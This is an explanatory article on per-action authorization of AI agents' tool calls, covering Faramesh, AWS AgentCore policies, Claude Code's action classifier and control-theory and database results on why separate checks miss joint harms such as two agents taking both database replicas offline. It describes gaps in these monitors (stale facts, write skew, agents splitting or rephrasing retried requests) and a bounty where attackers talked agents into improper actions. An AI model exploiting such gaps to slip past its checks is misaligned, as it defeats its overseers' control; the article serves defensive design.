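# What per-action authorization cannot guarantee when several AI agents act together

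## What does a check on each action do?

Per-action authorization is a way to control AI agents in which a program outside the agent examines each operation the agent proposes, just before it would run, and permits it, denies it or puts it on hold. An agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things outside the model, such as send an email, update a database, pay an invoice or restart a server. An action is one tool call with its arguments, such as which server to restart or how much money to pay. The model produces only text. Other software recognises a tool call in that text and carries it out, and the check happens between those two steps.

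*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world. When several agents work on the same systems, the owners will often also have rules about the agents' joint behaviour, for example that two of them must never switch off both copies of a database. Whether approving each action separately is enough to uphold such a rule depends largely on what information the check has when it decides.

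### Why valid credentials do not settle the question

Most computer systems base permission on identity. A user or program proves who it is, which is called authentication, and the system looks up what that identity may use. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by AWS engineers, gives the example of an online retailer's customer service agent, which needs access to refunds, discounts and customer records. The agent could still pay a refund above the limit, discount an excluded product, or open one customer's data while serving another. In all three cases its credentials are valid, but the amount, product or record is wrong.

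Agents widen the gap between identity and action because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the user who asks, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. This revives an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something that the requester had no authority to do. Agents have "passwords but no permission slips", as Uchibeke (2026) puts it in *Before the Tool Call*. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask whether this call, in the current context, falls within what the right principal (here, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts) delegated.

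### Faramesh, step by step

Faramesh (Fatmi, 2026) is a program that sits between agents and their tools, and every action with an outside effect has to pass through it.

The check first translates the agent's proposal into a standard form, *A*. A proposal may arrive as a sentence or as a structured call, and different agents word the same request differently. Faramesh extracts the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the scope of impact and the context. It discards the agent's stated reason for the action, fills in defaults and puts the fields in a fixed order. In Fatmi's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two structured calls, one using the word "deploy" and the other "release", all produce the same *A*. Without this step, a rule against deploying could miss a request to release. The translation works only if someone has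 already specified that the two words mean the same thing, and Fatmi counts the translator among the parts that users must trust.

A hash function then turns *A* into a short fingerprint, and Faramesh computes a decision:

*B*(*A*, *P*, *S*) ∈ {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

*P* is the set of policies in force, and *S* is the state, meaning the facts about the world that the check can use. Some policies, such as a list of allowed operations, need only *A*. Others also need *S*, and Fatmi's examples include rate limits, ceilings on total spending and limits on how many operations run at once. DEFER suspends the action until something changes, typically a human approving it. The approval becomes part of *S*, and Faramesh evaluates the function again instead of starting the action directly.

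The tool runs if and only if the answer is PERMIT. In the prototype, a permit is a signed token that contains the fingerprint of *A* and expires after a while, and the tool rejects any request without a matching token. An agent cannot obtain a token for a small refund and use it for a large one, because the two actions have different fingerprints.

Finally, Faramesh records the decision, whether or not the action ran. The record holds a sequence number, fingerprints of the action and the state, the policy version, the decision and the time. It also holds a hash of the previous record, so later tampering breaks the chain. An auditor can recompute the decision, or work out what a stricter policy would have decided, without touching any real system. The auditor can do this only if the operator has kept the original action, policy and state, because they cannot be recovered from the record.

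Fatmi claims four main benefits for the design. First, no action bypasses the check, provided that every route to every tool goes through it. Second, the same *A*, *P* and *S* always produce the same answer, because no language model takes part in the decision. The answer is therefore predictable but not necessarily right, and Fatmi expressly leaves the quality of the policy to whoever writes it. Third, if the check crashes, times out or lacks a policy, the action does not run. Fourth, the record permits replay, provided that somebody preserved the inputs.

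Fatmi tested a prototype of Faramesh with synthetic requests on a single workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, and all 200 induced failures ended in a denial or a deferral. When 64 parallel workers sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice. Faramesh prevents double execution with an atomic step, which a second worker cannot interrupt. This protection covers only copies of the same action, because different actions have different fingerprints and do not block each other.

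Fatmi reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid token. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test set-up. By this formula, however, the shortfall consists of actions that executed without a valid token, which the design is supposed to prevent.

Fatmi is affiliated with The Faramesh Labs, the company that builds Faramesh, the reference implementation of the paper's design. This matters most for the paper's largest claim, that such a boundary is necessary and no existing kind of system can substitute for it. The argument for that claim is partly definitional, because Fatmi would count any rival that added a standard form for actions and a mandatory check as the same boundary under another name. The design's mechanics do not depend on the claim.

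Uchibeke, who also works for a vendor, describes a similar design and tested it against live attackers. In the Open Agent Passport, the agent carries a signed list of its capabilities and limits, and a fixed procedure compares each tool call with that list. Attackers competed for a $5,000 bounty by trying to talk the agent into improper actions. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group made 879 attempts and none succeeded. The groups were not identical, and the policy accounted for much of the difference, but the contrast is good evidence that an outside check can stop a forbidden call even after somebody has fooled the model. Uchibeke also lists what the design does not defend against, including actions within the agent's authority that have unintended side effects.

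### Checks in use in 2026

Large developers now ship such checks. AWS made one generally available on 3 March, according to its post *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and it includes a gateway between the agents and their tools. Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. A typical rule in the post allows bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, with an exception for limited editions and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the login and the quantity from the model's tool call, so the rule depends on both identity and action. Fatmi describes Cedar, the language these rules are written in, as designed for decisions about static principals, actions and resources. The discount rule suggests that Cedar differs less from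 Faramesh than this description implies.

Rules in AWS's product can also depend on earlier actions. According to its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule may require that an approval came before a transfer, block an action after a set number of uses, or keep a running total under a budget. A check whose state includes earlier actions is history-aware, but it still decides about one action at a time. These rules cover what happened earlier in the same session, so two agents working in separate sessions would not appear in each other's history.

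Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a classifier to check actions rather than relying on fixed rules alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This mode has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since 14 August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still applies a user's explicit prohibitions before the classifier reviews a call.

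A classifier lacks the firm guarantee of a fixed rule, but it covers more cases because nobody has to foresee each bad command. In a company-run study, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for permission. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a fair reason to prefer the classifier to a tired human, though Anthropic says that using the classifier does not eliminate risk and recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The study also tested only single commands that were clearly dangerous on their own, not commands that do harm only in combination.

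### Two agents, two replicas

Harm in combination is where Fatmi draws the line. Faramesh can serve many agents at once, but it evaluates each of their actions independently. Nothing in the architecture relates one decision to another, across agents or over time, "beyond what is encoded in *P* and *S*". The paper therefore places three things outside its scope: mutual exclusion across plans, deadlock avoidance and the safety of collective intent. (Fatmi defends the exclusion as deliberate, on the ground that authorizing plans would undermine the guarantees for single actions.)

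Suppose a company keeps its customer database on two replicas, R1 and R2, which are identical copies on separate servers. Either can handle all customer requests alone. Both need a security update, and a replica has to be offline to receive it. Agent 1 maintains R1 and agent 2 maintains R2. Each agent has three actions to perform: take its replica offline, install the update, and bring the replica back online. The company's one rule for the pair is that at most one replica may be offline at any time.

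Suppose the policy lets a maintenance agent take its own database replica offline at night. Agent 1 asks to take R1 offline, and the check permits it because the agent, the replica and the hour all match the policy. Agent 2 asks to take R2 offline, and the check permits that for the same reason. Both decisions are correct under the policy, but both replicas are now offline and customers get no answer from the database.

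A trace is the sequence of actions in a run, with the two agents' steps interleaved. The company's rule is a group property because it concerns what the agents do together, and no single action in the trace breaks it alone. It is also a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A trace that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment. Here the violation occurs when the second replica goes offline, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

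Mutual exclusion is a safety property requiring that at most one agent at a time use a given resource or be in a given phase of work. In the example, the phase runs from taking a replica offline to bringing it back. Mutual exclusion between the two agents is enough to keep the company's rule if nothing else takes replicas offline. But if R1 can also crash on its own, agent 2 could cause the outage while working alone, even with mutual exclusion.

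A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that both replicas get their update. No particular moment violates it, since an agent that has waited all night may still get its turn in the morning. Safety and liveness requirements can conflict. A check that denied every request would meet the safety requirement that both replicas are never offline at once, but neither replica would get its update. In Fatmi's narrower usage, safety means that no action runs without a permit, and liveness means that every submitted action eventually receives a decision. DEFER counts as a decision, so an agent could wait forever without violating liveness in that sense.

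A deadlock is a form of endless waiting in which each agent in a set waits for something that only another agent in the set can release. Suppose that after its outage, the company requires each agent to reserve both replicas before it starts work. Agent 1 reserves R1 and waits for R2, while agent 2 has reserved R2 and waits for R1. Neither update can begin because neither agent releases the replica it holds.

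Collective intent is the least settled of the terms, and Fatmi does not define it. It can be read as the goal or the combined effect of several agents' actions, judged against what their principals authorized. The company authorized an update of R1 and an update of R2, but not the outage that the two updates together caused. The agents need not have planned the outage or even known of each other. The term also covers cases in which agents do pursue a shared goal and divide it into steps that each look harmless.

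Fatmi's qualification about *P* and *S* means that a per-action check can prevent more than the list of exclusions suggests. The company could include the status of both replicas in *S* and add a rule to *P* that neither replica may go offline while the other is down. The check would then deny or defer agent 2's request, while still handling one action at a time. This works only if the status in *S* is still true when the action takes effect, and it doesn't ensure that agent 2's request is ever approved.

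## Which group properties can separate checks guarantee?

Suppose two agents each have their own check, and neither check has any information about the other agent. These checks can still enforce some joint rules but not others, and a short proof shows which.

### Rules that split into one rule per agent

Let *A*₁ be the set of actions that check 1 permits agent 1 to take, and *A*₂ the set that check 2 permits agent 2 to take. Neither check uses any information about the other agent, so each permits the same actions whatever the other agent does. The combinations that go through are therefore exactly the pairs (*x*, *y*) with *x* in *A*₁ and *y* in *A*₂, which is the set *A*₁ × *A*₂.

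A group rule for two agents defines a set of acceptable pairs of actions, one from each agent. Separate checks can enforce the rule exactly, allowing every acceptable pair and no other, only if it splits into one rule for agent 1 and one for agent 2. The rule does not split if swapping the second actions of any two acceptable pairs produces an unacceptable pair.

The rule that agent 1 may not read payroll data and agent 2 may not email customers passes the test. The rule that database replicas R1 and R2 must never both be offline fails it. Agent 1 may take R1 offline while agent 2 leaves R2 running, and agent 2 may take R2 offline while agent 1 leaves R1 running. Swapping agent 2's actions between these two cases gives a pair in which both replicas go offline.

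In the proof, *x* and *y* can each be a single action or a whole night's work, so the result also applies to a check that considers only its own agent's history. A more intelligent check would have the same limit, because the limit comes from the information available to the check.

The company could, however, allow agent 1 to take R1 offline only before 2 a.m. and agent 2 to take R2 offline only after 2 a.m. Each rule can be checked separately, and together they keep the replicas from being offline at once, provided that agent 1 has R1 running again by 2 a.m. The rules are stricter than the company needs, because agent 2 cannot take R2 offline at 1 a.m. even if agent 1 has nothing to do that night. Separate checks can often enforce a stricter rule that can be divided into one rule per agent, but this means refusing some harmless combinations of actions.

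### A shared budget

Suppose two purchasing agents share a spending limit of $10,000, and each asks to pay a $6,000 invoice. If each check counts only one agent's spending against the full limit, both payments pass and the agents spend $12,000.

The owner could instead split the limit into fixed shares of 5,000 per agent. The total then stays within 10,000 whatever the agents do, and the checks need not communicate. But neither agent can pay a 6,000 invoice, even if the other spends nothing all month. With shares of 6,000 and 4,000, agent 1 could pay it but agent 2 could not. An owner who knew the agents' plans in advance could set the shares to match, but no fixed split covers a 6,000 invoice that could go to either agent. If all pairs of amounts within the limit were equally likely, the even split would allow more of them than any other fixed split, but still only half.

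A shared running total avoids this waste. When an agent asks to spend *r*, the check reads the amount *s* that both agents have spent so far and permits the payment if *s* + *r* ≤ 10,000. The first 6,000 invoice passes, but the second does not, because it would bring the total to 12,000. A lone 6,000 invoice always passes. However, the checks must be coordinated, because if both read *s* = 0 before either adds its payment, both payments are permitted and the total exceeds the limit again.

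*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes the same failure. A user authorizes the purchase of one item, an agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item, and they buy two. The survey's remedy is to have the system reserve items before a purchase. The system checks the remaining quantity and sets part of it aside in one atomic step, so two agents cannot both reserve the last item.

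A system that reserves money for a payment must also decide when to release the reservation. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, and Zhou and Zhang would keep counting the money as possibly spent until the payment service confirms the outcome. Retries are also harder to detect with agents. Ordinary software gives a repeated request the same identifier, so that the service can recognize the repeat and ignore it. After a timeout, an agent may instead make a new plan, split the request in two or switch to another tool, and the repeat then looks like a new request. Zhou and Zhang give this as one reason why the established tools for database transactions do not fully solve the problem for agents. A company may therefore pay the same invoice twice under two identifiers, but its total spending cannot exceed the limit as long as every route to a payment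 draws on the same running total.

### Rules about time, and four ways to fail them

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements like these. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: **G** means "at every moment from now on" and **F** means "now or at some later moment". The company's two requirements for the replicas become:

**G** ¬(*off*₁ ∧ *off*₂)

**G** (*wait*ᵢ → **F** *turn*ᵢ), for each agent *i*

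The first formula means that R1 and R2 are never both offline, which is a safety property. The second means that whenever an agent is waiting, it eventually gets its turn, which is a liveness property. The budget rule, **G** (*spent* ≤ 10,000), is another safety property.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties in a related notation for systems in which one agent divides a user's task among others. One property requires that every user request eventually gets a response. In the paper's example of a financial planner, a safety property forbids the agent that handles transactions from investing before another agent has calculated the risk. Writing a rule this precisely lets engineers look for violations in a design before anyone runs it, but does not show whether a check on each action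 could enforce the rule.

Per-action checks can fail to uphold a group rule for four reasons:

- The check lacks a fact on which the rule depends, such as whether R1 is offline.
- The check has the fact, but the fact changes before the action takes effect.
- The rule requires something to happen, and refusing actions cannot make it happen.
- The rule compares the present run with other possible runs, so even a complete record of the present run does not settle it.

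Giving the check more state supplies facts it was missing, and making the check and the effect atomic keeps those facts from going out of date before the effect occurs. Neither measure makes a stalled agent finish its work or supplies information about runs that did not take place.

### Which facts does each check need?

Control engineers studied the problem of missing facts long before language models. In *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992), separate local controllers, called supervisors, must enforce a constraint on a whole system. The system produces a sequence of events. Each supervisor observes some of the events and can disable some of them, but there may be events that no supervisor can disable. Rudie and Wonham found a necessary and sufficient condition for suitable supervisors to exist.

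When the supervisors do not communicate and must enforce the requirement exactly, the condition has two main parts. First, the requirement must be controllable, meaning that an event no supervisor can disable never leads from an acceptable history to an unacceptable one. Second, it must be coobservable. Roughly, this means that whenever an event would break the requirement, at least one supervisor that can disable the event can tell from its own observations that it should. A supervisor cannot tell this when another acceptable history looks the same to it but requires the event to remain possible.

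In the replica example, check 2 can disable the event "R2 goes offline", but it observes only agent 2. It therefore cannot distinguish a night when R1 has gone offline from a night when nothing has happened. It should refuse to let R2 go offline in the first case and permit it in the second, so the requirement is not coobservable. Letting each check also observe when the other replica goes offline and comes back removes this obstacle. The checks need no other information about the agents, so the theory identifies which facts to share, while the splitting argument shows only that the checks must share something.

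Crashes are a problem of controllability. If R1 crashes while R2 is offline for its update, both replicas are down, and no check could have prevented the crash, even with better information. The company would have to settle for a weaker rule, such as forbidding agents to take a replica offline while the other is down.

The theory assumes a model of everything the system might do. Nobody has such a model of a language model's choices, but the owner of a group of agents could describe the tools and their effects, and treat any sequence of tool calls as possible. In its basic form, the theory also assumes that events happen one at a time and that supervisors observe them without delay.

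Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some control problems whose requirements are not coobservable have no solution unless the supervisors exchange information. Nor is there a general method for finding separate supervisors that enforce a stricter rule instead. A lecture handout by Schmidt cites a result by Tripakis (2004) that, for requirements that are not coobservable, the problem of finding separate supervisors that merely stay within the requirement is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves it in every case. Supervisors that forbid everything are easy to find, but it is hard to find ones that still let the system complete its tasks. Particular problems can still have solutions, such as fixed budget shares and time slots.

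### When can a check rely on an outdated copy?

Database engineers face a similar question when several servers hold copies of the same data. They want each server to approve operations using only its own copy, which may be out of date, and to reconcile the copies later. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014), Bailis, Fekete and colleagues worked out when this is safe.

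Their model has a set of transactions *T*, which are groups of operations that belong together, and an invariant *I*, which is a condition that every state of the database must satisfy. A merge operation, written ⊔, combines two copies that have diverged. The transactions are invariant confluent with respect to *I* if the following holds:

For all valid states *D*ᵢ and *D*ⱼ that copies can reach from a common starting state, *D*ᵢ ⊔ *D*ⱼ is also valid.

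Every state the copies pass through on the way must be valid. According to the theorem, a system can, without coordination, keep every copy valid, answer every transaction and eventually bring the copies into agreement if and only if the transactions are invariant confluent.

In one direction of the proof, merging valid states always gives a valid state, so each server can check transactions against its own copy and merge later without breaking the invariant. In the other direction, two transactions are each harmless alone but conflict when merged. Suppose two servers lose their connection and each receives one of the transactions. Each server has to answer, and its own copy shows no problem, so it accepts. When the connection returns, the merged state breaks the invariant. To prevent this, a server would have to wait for the other, refuse a transaction that looks harmless, or never merge.

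The shared budget is one such case, because each copy records a valid payment of 6,000 but the merged total is 12,000. The replica rule closely matches an example from Bailis and colleagues in which a database must always contain at least one user, but two transactions each remove a different user. The table applies some of their results to rules for agents.

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
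|---|---|---|
| A record may never contain a forbidden value, such as a discount on an excluded product | Any change | Yes |
| A total must stay below a ceiling | Increase it | No |
| A total must stay below a ceiling | Decrease it | Yes |
| At least one of several items must remain | Remove an item | No |
| Order numbers must be unique | An agent demands a particular number | No |
| Order numbers must be unique | The system picks any free number | Yes |

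Servers can pick unique numbers without coordination because the owner can give each one its own range. Giving each agent a fixed share of a budget uses the same idea, but an agent can rarely choose the amount of an invoice. Its check therefore refuses any payment larger than its remaining share, even when the overall limit would allow it. Under the theorem, such a refusal is a failure to answer the transaction properly.

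The analysis protects only the invariants it is given, so the result depends on someone stating them correctly and completely. It also assumes that the transactions are known in advance, and invariant confluence is undecidable for arbitrary programs. Bailis and colleagues therefore classified common pairs of invariant and operation by hand, and they suggest treating any unfamiliar pair as potentially unsafe. An owner of agents could do the same for a fixed set of tools, even without being able to predict which tool a model will choose. For tools that act on the world, merging has a looser meaning, which is that both effects occur.

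Databases avoid coordination mainly for speed. Bailis and colleagues estimated that two servers in one data centre could complete at most 1,125 coordinated transactions per second, while servers at eight sites around the world could complete only about two. They found that ten of the twelve rules in a standard benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier required no coordination. Their prototype kept coordination to a minimum and reached 12.7 million transactions per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best result.

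Agents that pay invoices or restart databases act far less often than this, so speed is usually a weak argument against giving their checks a shared record. Availability is a better argument, because a check that cannot reach the shared record has to wait or refuse the action, and this may stop even agents that don't conflict with each other.

### Facts that change after the check

A check with access to all the relevant facts can still permit an action that breaks the rule. Suppose check 1 finds that R2 is online and permits agent 1 to take R1 offline. Before R1 goes down, check 2 finds that R1 is online and permits agent 2 to take R2 offline. Both resources can then go offline, even though both decisions were correct and based on accurate information. Such a gap between a decision and its effect can occur in Faramesh, for example, because its permits stay valid for some time.

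A reservation closes this gap without freezing the whole system. When check 1 grants permission, it also marks R1 as offline in the shared record, although R1 is still serving customers. Check 2 then refuses or defers agent 2's request. The decision and the mark must be one atomic step, but R1 can go offline later. The mark must stay until it is certain that R1 is running again or never went down, and every way of taking a replica offline must use the same record.

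Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, separate errors in the facts from errors in the decision. With *c* for the true circumstances and *ĉ* for the description that reaches the check, they write:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(*ĉ* ≠ *c*) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | *ĉ* = *c*)

Their proofs concern only the second term, the risk of a wrong decision on correct facts. The first term includes outdated information about a service, misclassified documents, and missing labels on risky tools. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy, and they use the distinction between the two terms to interpret the remaining failures. A proof that a check always decides correctly therefore does not cover the whole system.

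### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Even a check with complete and current information has limits. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established the basic result about them. It considers mechanisms that monitor the steps of a running system, called the target, and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism's decisions can depend only on what the target has done so far, not on what it will do next or might have done instead.

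He defines a policy as any condition on the set of all runs that a target can produce. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three requirements. Here *p*(*σ*) means that run *σ* is acceptable.

1. The policy judges each run alone. A set of runs satisfies it if and only if *p*(*σ*) holds for every run *σ* in the set.
2. A bad beginning cannot become good. If *p*(*τ*) is false for a finite run *τ*, then *p* is false for every continuation of *τ*. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair, because the target might stop first.
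3. Every bad run is already bad after finitely many steps. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which to intervene.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, and no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not one. The requirement that every waiting agent eventually gets its turn fails the third condition because no particular step violates it. Stopping an agent would not help either. If agent 1 takes R1 offline and then does nothing, the check can keep agent 2 from causing an outage, but it cannot make agent 1 finish.

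Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property but doesn't make it enforceable. "No agent waits more than an hour" is a safety property because the violation occurs when the hour is over. Schneider uses a rule of this form to show that some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor can prevent a violation only by stopping the steps that lead to it, and it cannot stop time. If the rule counted the target's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the target, but that would do little to help the waiting agent.

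The theorem assumes that the monitor has enough memory for the relevant history, receives every relevant step, can stop the target, and is safe from tampering by the target. Schneider does not regard the memory requirement as a serious limit in practice. However, a monitor's ability to stop the target is often incomplete. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a later extension of the theory that distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. In the replicas example, the monitor can prevent an agent's request but can only observe a crash.

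Denying one tool call and letting the agent try something else is milder than stopping the target altogether, but it still cannot guarantee liveness. Schneider notes that adding monitors which notify the target of a violation, so that it can substitute another step, would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Edit automata are more powerful monitors that can both suppress and insert actions. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) explains that they can enforce some liveness properties. In the example, such a monitor might bring R1 back online after agent 1 had stalled. It would then be doing part of the agent's work, and it would have to know that restarting a half-updated database was safe.

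Schneider allows a monitor's target to be an entire system, which can include several agents. If one monitor receives the steps of both agents in order and can block any of them, "never both offline" is an ordinary safety property of that system, and the monitor can enforce it as long as agents are the only cause of downtime. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out enforcing group safety rules. The splitting argument depends on each monitor having only its own agent as its target. Schneider also proposes distributing enforcement among separate machines, which he finds attractive when all the events that matter to a policy occur on one machine, but the replica rule depends on events on two machines.

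Rules that compare runs fail his first requirement. Suppose agent 1 reads confidential salary data, agent 2 publishes a staff schedule, and the company requires that the schedule reveal nothing about the salaries. No single run shows whether the agents complied, because that depends on whether agent 2 would have published the same schedule if the salaries had been different. A rule like this, which applies to a set of runs rather than to each run separately, is called a hyperproperty. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as forbidding agent 2 to publish anything after agent 1 has read the data, but that rule also blocks schedules that reveal nothing.

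### Why narrower permissions are not enough

Some recent designs for controlling agents come with proofs that combining policies never gives an agent more permissions. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a policy language in which a company, department and team can each add policies. The combined policy allows only what every policy allows, forbids what any policy forbids, and applies the lowest of their numeric limits. The paper proves three theorems: adding a policy can only narrow the permissions, a resource that any policy forbids stays forbidden, and no combination restores access that the base policy denied.

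Tripathi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for policies that also cover memory, budgets, human approval and record-keeping. They add that their way of combining policies produces the least restrictive policy that satisfies all of them. Combining policies in these ways stops an agent from gaining access to a forbidden tool by delegating the task to another agent with weaker restrictions.

But the theorems concern one request under several policies, whereas a group rule concerns several requests together. Suppose the company limits each agent's spending to 10,000 and the department limits it to 8,000. The combined limit is 8,000, as the theorems guarantee. Two agents can each spend 6,000 and stay within that limit, but their total of 12,000 exceeds even the company's limit for one agent. Combining the policies reduces the actions each agent may take, but the checks still allow any permitted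 action by one agent alongside any permitted action by the other.

Tripathi and colleagues recognize this problem for budgets. Their basic rule gives a delegated agent no more than the delegating agent has left. If an agent with 10,000 left delegates to two others at the same time, each could receive up to 10,000. They therefore add a second rule:

*amount the delegating agent keeps* + *sum of the amounts reserved for the others* ≤ *amount remaining*

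The reservations have to be atomic, so that two agents cannot reserve the same money. This rule is what protects the shared limit, since the theorem about combining policies would hold even without it. The idea could be extended to the replicas by treating permission to take one offline as a budget of one unit. But that unit would have to be restored when the replica came back online, whereas a spending budget only runs down.

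The attacks Rajagopalan and Rao consider include sequences in which each operation appears authorized but the whole violates policy. Their language can require a signed statement that an earlier operation is complete, such as anonymizing data before an agent exports it. This works for rules about order because a completed step stays completed. The replica rule, however, depends on a condition that can change. If R1 goes down a minute after midnight, a signed statement that it was online at midnight is still genuine but doesn't show that R1 is online now.

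Removing permissions can even cause a violation. Schneider points out that ruling out some of a system's runs never breaks a safety property, so a rule that the checks already guarantee still holds under any further restriction. Many arrangements, however, rely partly on the agents' good conduct. Under the time slots described earlier, R1 has to be back online before agent 2 starts at 2 a.m., and no check ensures this. Suppose an administrator bars agent 1 from changing anything on R1 after 1:30. If the update is still running then, the check will refuse agent 1's request to bring R1 back online. At 2 a.m. agent 2 takes R2 offline, with permission, and the customers lose the database. The checks had always allowed R1 and R2 to be offline together, and before the new restriction only agent 1's punctuality had prevented it.

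## Why can two approved actions break mutual exclusion?

After its outage, the company puts the status of both replicas into the state *S* and adds a rule that neither replica may go offline while the other is down. Customers can still lose the database, as happens here when the two agents ask a second apart:

| Time | Event | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00:00 | Check 1 reads "R2 is up" and permits agent 1 to take R1 offline | up | up |
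| 1:00:01 | Check 2 reads "R1 is up" and permits agent 2 to take R2 offline | up | up |
| 1:00:04 | Agent 1's command takes effect | offline | up |
| 1:00:05 | Agent 2's command takes effect | offline | offline |

The arrangement has two faults: a gap between check and use, and a pattern that database engineers call write skew. Distinguishing them matters because fixing one does not always fix the other.

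### The gap between check and use

A check-to-use race occurs when a program checks a fact and acts on it after the fact has changed. In the table, only agent 2 acts on an outdated fact. When R1 goes offline at 1:00:04, R2 is still up, as it was at check 1, but R1 has already been down for a second when R2 goes offline at 1:00:05.

Checking R1 again just before 1:00:05 would have stopped agent 2, but rechecking only shortens the gap between check and action. If both checks run again at 1:00:03, both replicas are still up, so both checks pass and the outage still happens.

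A race of this kind disrupted much of Amazon's cloud in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it began in the software that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. DNS is the directory that translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. One program, the planner, regularly produced new plans for these records. Three independent copies of another program, the enactor, put the plans into force, working through a list of service names. Then the following happened:

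1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It did this only once, before starting on the list.
2. It ran into unusual delays and kept retrying. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and another enactor quickly applied one of them to the whole list.
3. The faster enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
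5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the network addresses for that name disappeared.

The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers repaired it by hand. Customers in the region could not open new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and other services had problems until the following afternoon.

This case involved conventional automation, not AI agents, but it is relevant because the enactors already used transactions. They replaced each plan atomically, so two enactors could not leave a name with a mixture of two plans. However, they compared the plans' ages before the transaction. If every transaction had compared the two plans before replacing one, the old plan would have failed the comparison. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and announced that it would fix the race before switching the automation on again.

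### Write skew

In write skew, two transactions each keep a rule on the data they read but break it together, because each changes something the other has read. Let *u*₁ be 1 when R1 is up and 0 when it is offline, and define *u*₂ in the same way for R2. The company's rule is *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≥ 1, and the agents' transactions are:

*T*₁: if *u*₂ = 1, set *u*₁ to 0

*T*₂: if *u*₁ = 1, set *u*₂ to 0

Both replicas are up at the start, so the state is (1, 1). *T*₁ alone leads to (0, 1) and *T*₂ alone leads to (1, 0), and both results satisfy the rule. If one transaction runs after the other finishes, it reads a 0 and changes nothing. But if both read before either writes, the result is (0, 0), which violates the rule.

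A database that only prevents two transactions from changing the same item will not prevent this problem, because *T*₁ changes *u*₁ and *T*₂ changes *u*₂. Putting the check inside the transaction would have helped Amazon, but it is not always enough. Some databases let each transaction work from a snapshot, a consistent copy of the data from when the transaction began. Each transaction then checks and writes as a unit, but both transactions may use snapshots in which both replicas are up, so both checks pass.

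The strictest database setting, serializable, prevents write skew. It requires the result to match that of running the transactions one at a time in some order. Neither order produces (0, 0), so the database has to refuse or repeat one of them. But this guarantee covers only the database's own records. If *u*₁ is an entry in a table and R1 is a server that takes four seconds to shut down, the entries can be correct while the servers do not yet match them.

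### Making the reservation an action

In the table, each permission depends on the other replica being up, which somebody else can change. The company can avoid this problem by making the reservation described earlier a separate checked action, so that permission depends on a fact that only the agent itself can change.

It creates a single maintenance slot and records the holder in the shared state. The value of *slot* is "free", 1 or 2. Agent *i* can take three actions that involve the slot, and each has its own check:

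- **Reserve the slot.** If *slot* is free, set it to *i* and permit the action. Otherwise defer it. Reading and setting the value are one atomic step.
- **Take replica *i* offline.** Permit this only if *slot* = *i*.
- **Release the slot.** Permit this only if *slot* = *i*, replica *i* is running and no command to shut it down is still on its way. Then set *slot* to free.

This works because replica *i* is offline or has a shutdown command outstanding only if *slot* = *i*. That condition holds at the start, when both replicas are up and no commands are outstanding, and no action can break it. A reservation changes *slot* only when it is free, which by the condition means that both replicas are up with no shutdown outstanding. A shutdown command for replica *i* can begin only while *slot* = *i*, and a release happens only when replica *i* is running with no shutdown outstanding. Because *slot*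 has only one value at a time, agents can never have both replicas offline.

A delay between the check and the shutdown no longer matters, because agent 1's permission depends on *slot* = 1 and agent 2 cannot change that. Per-action authorization is therefore enough to enforce mutual exclusion in this case. But someone has to identify the conflict in advance and create the slot, and the check on a reservation has to change the shared state as well as read it.

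### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

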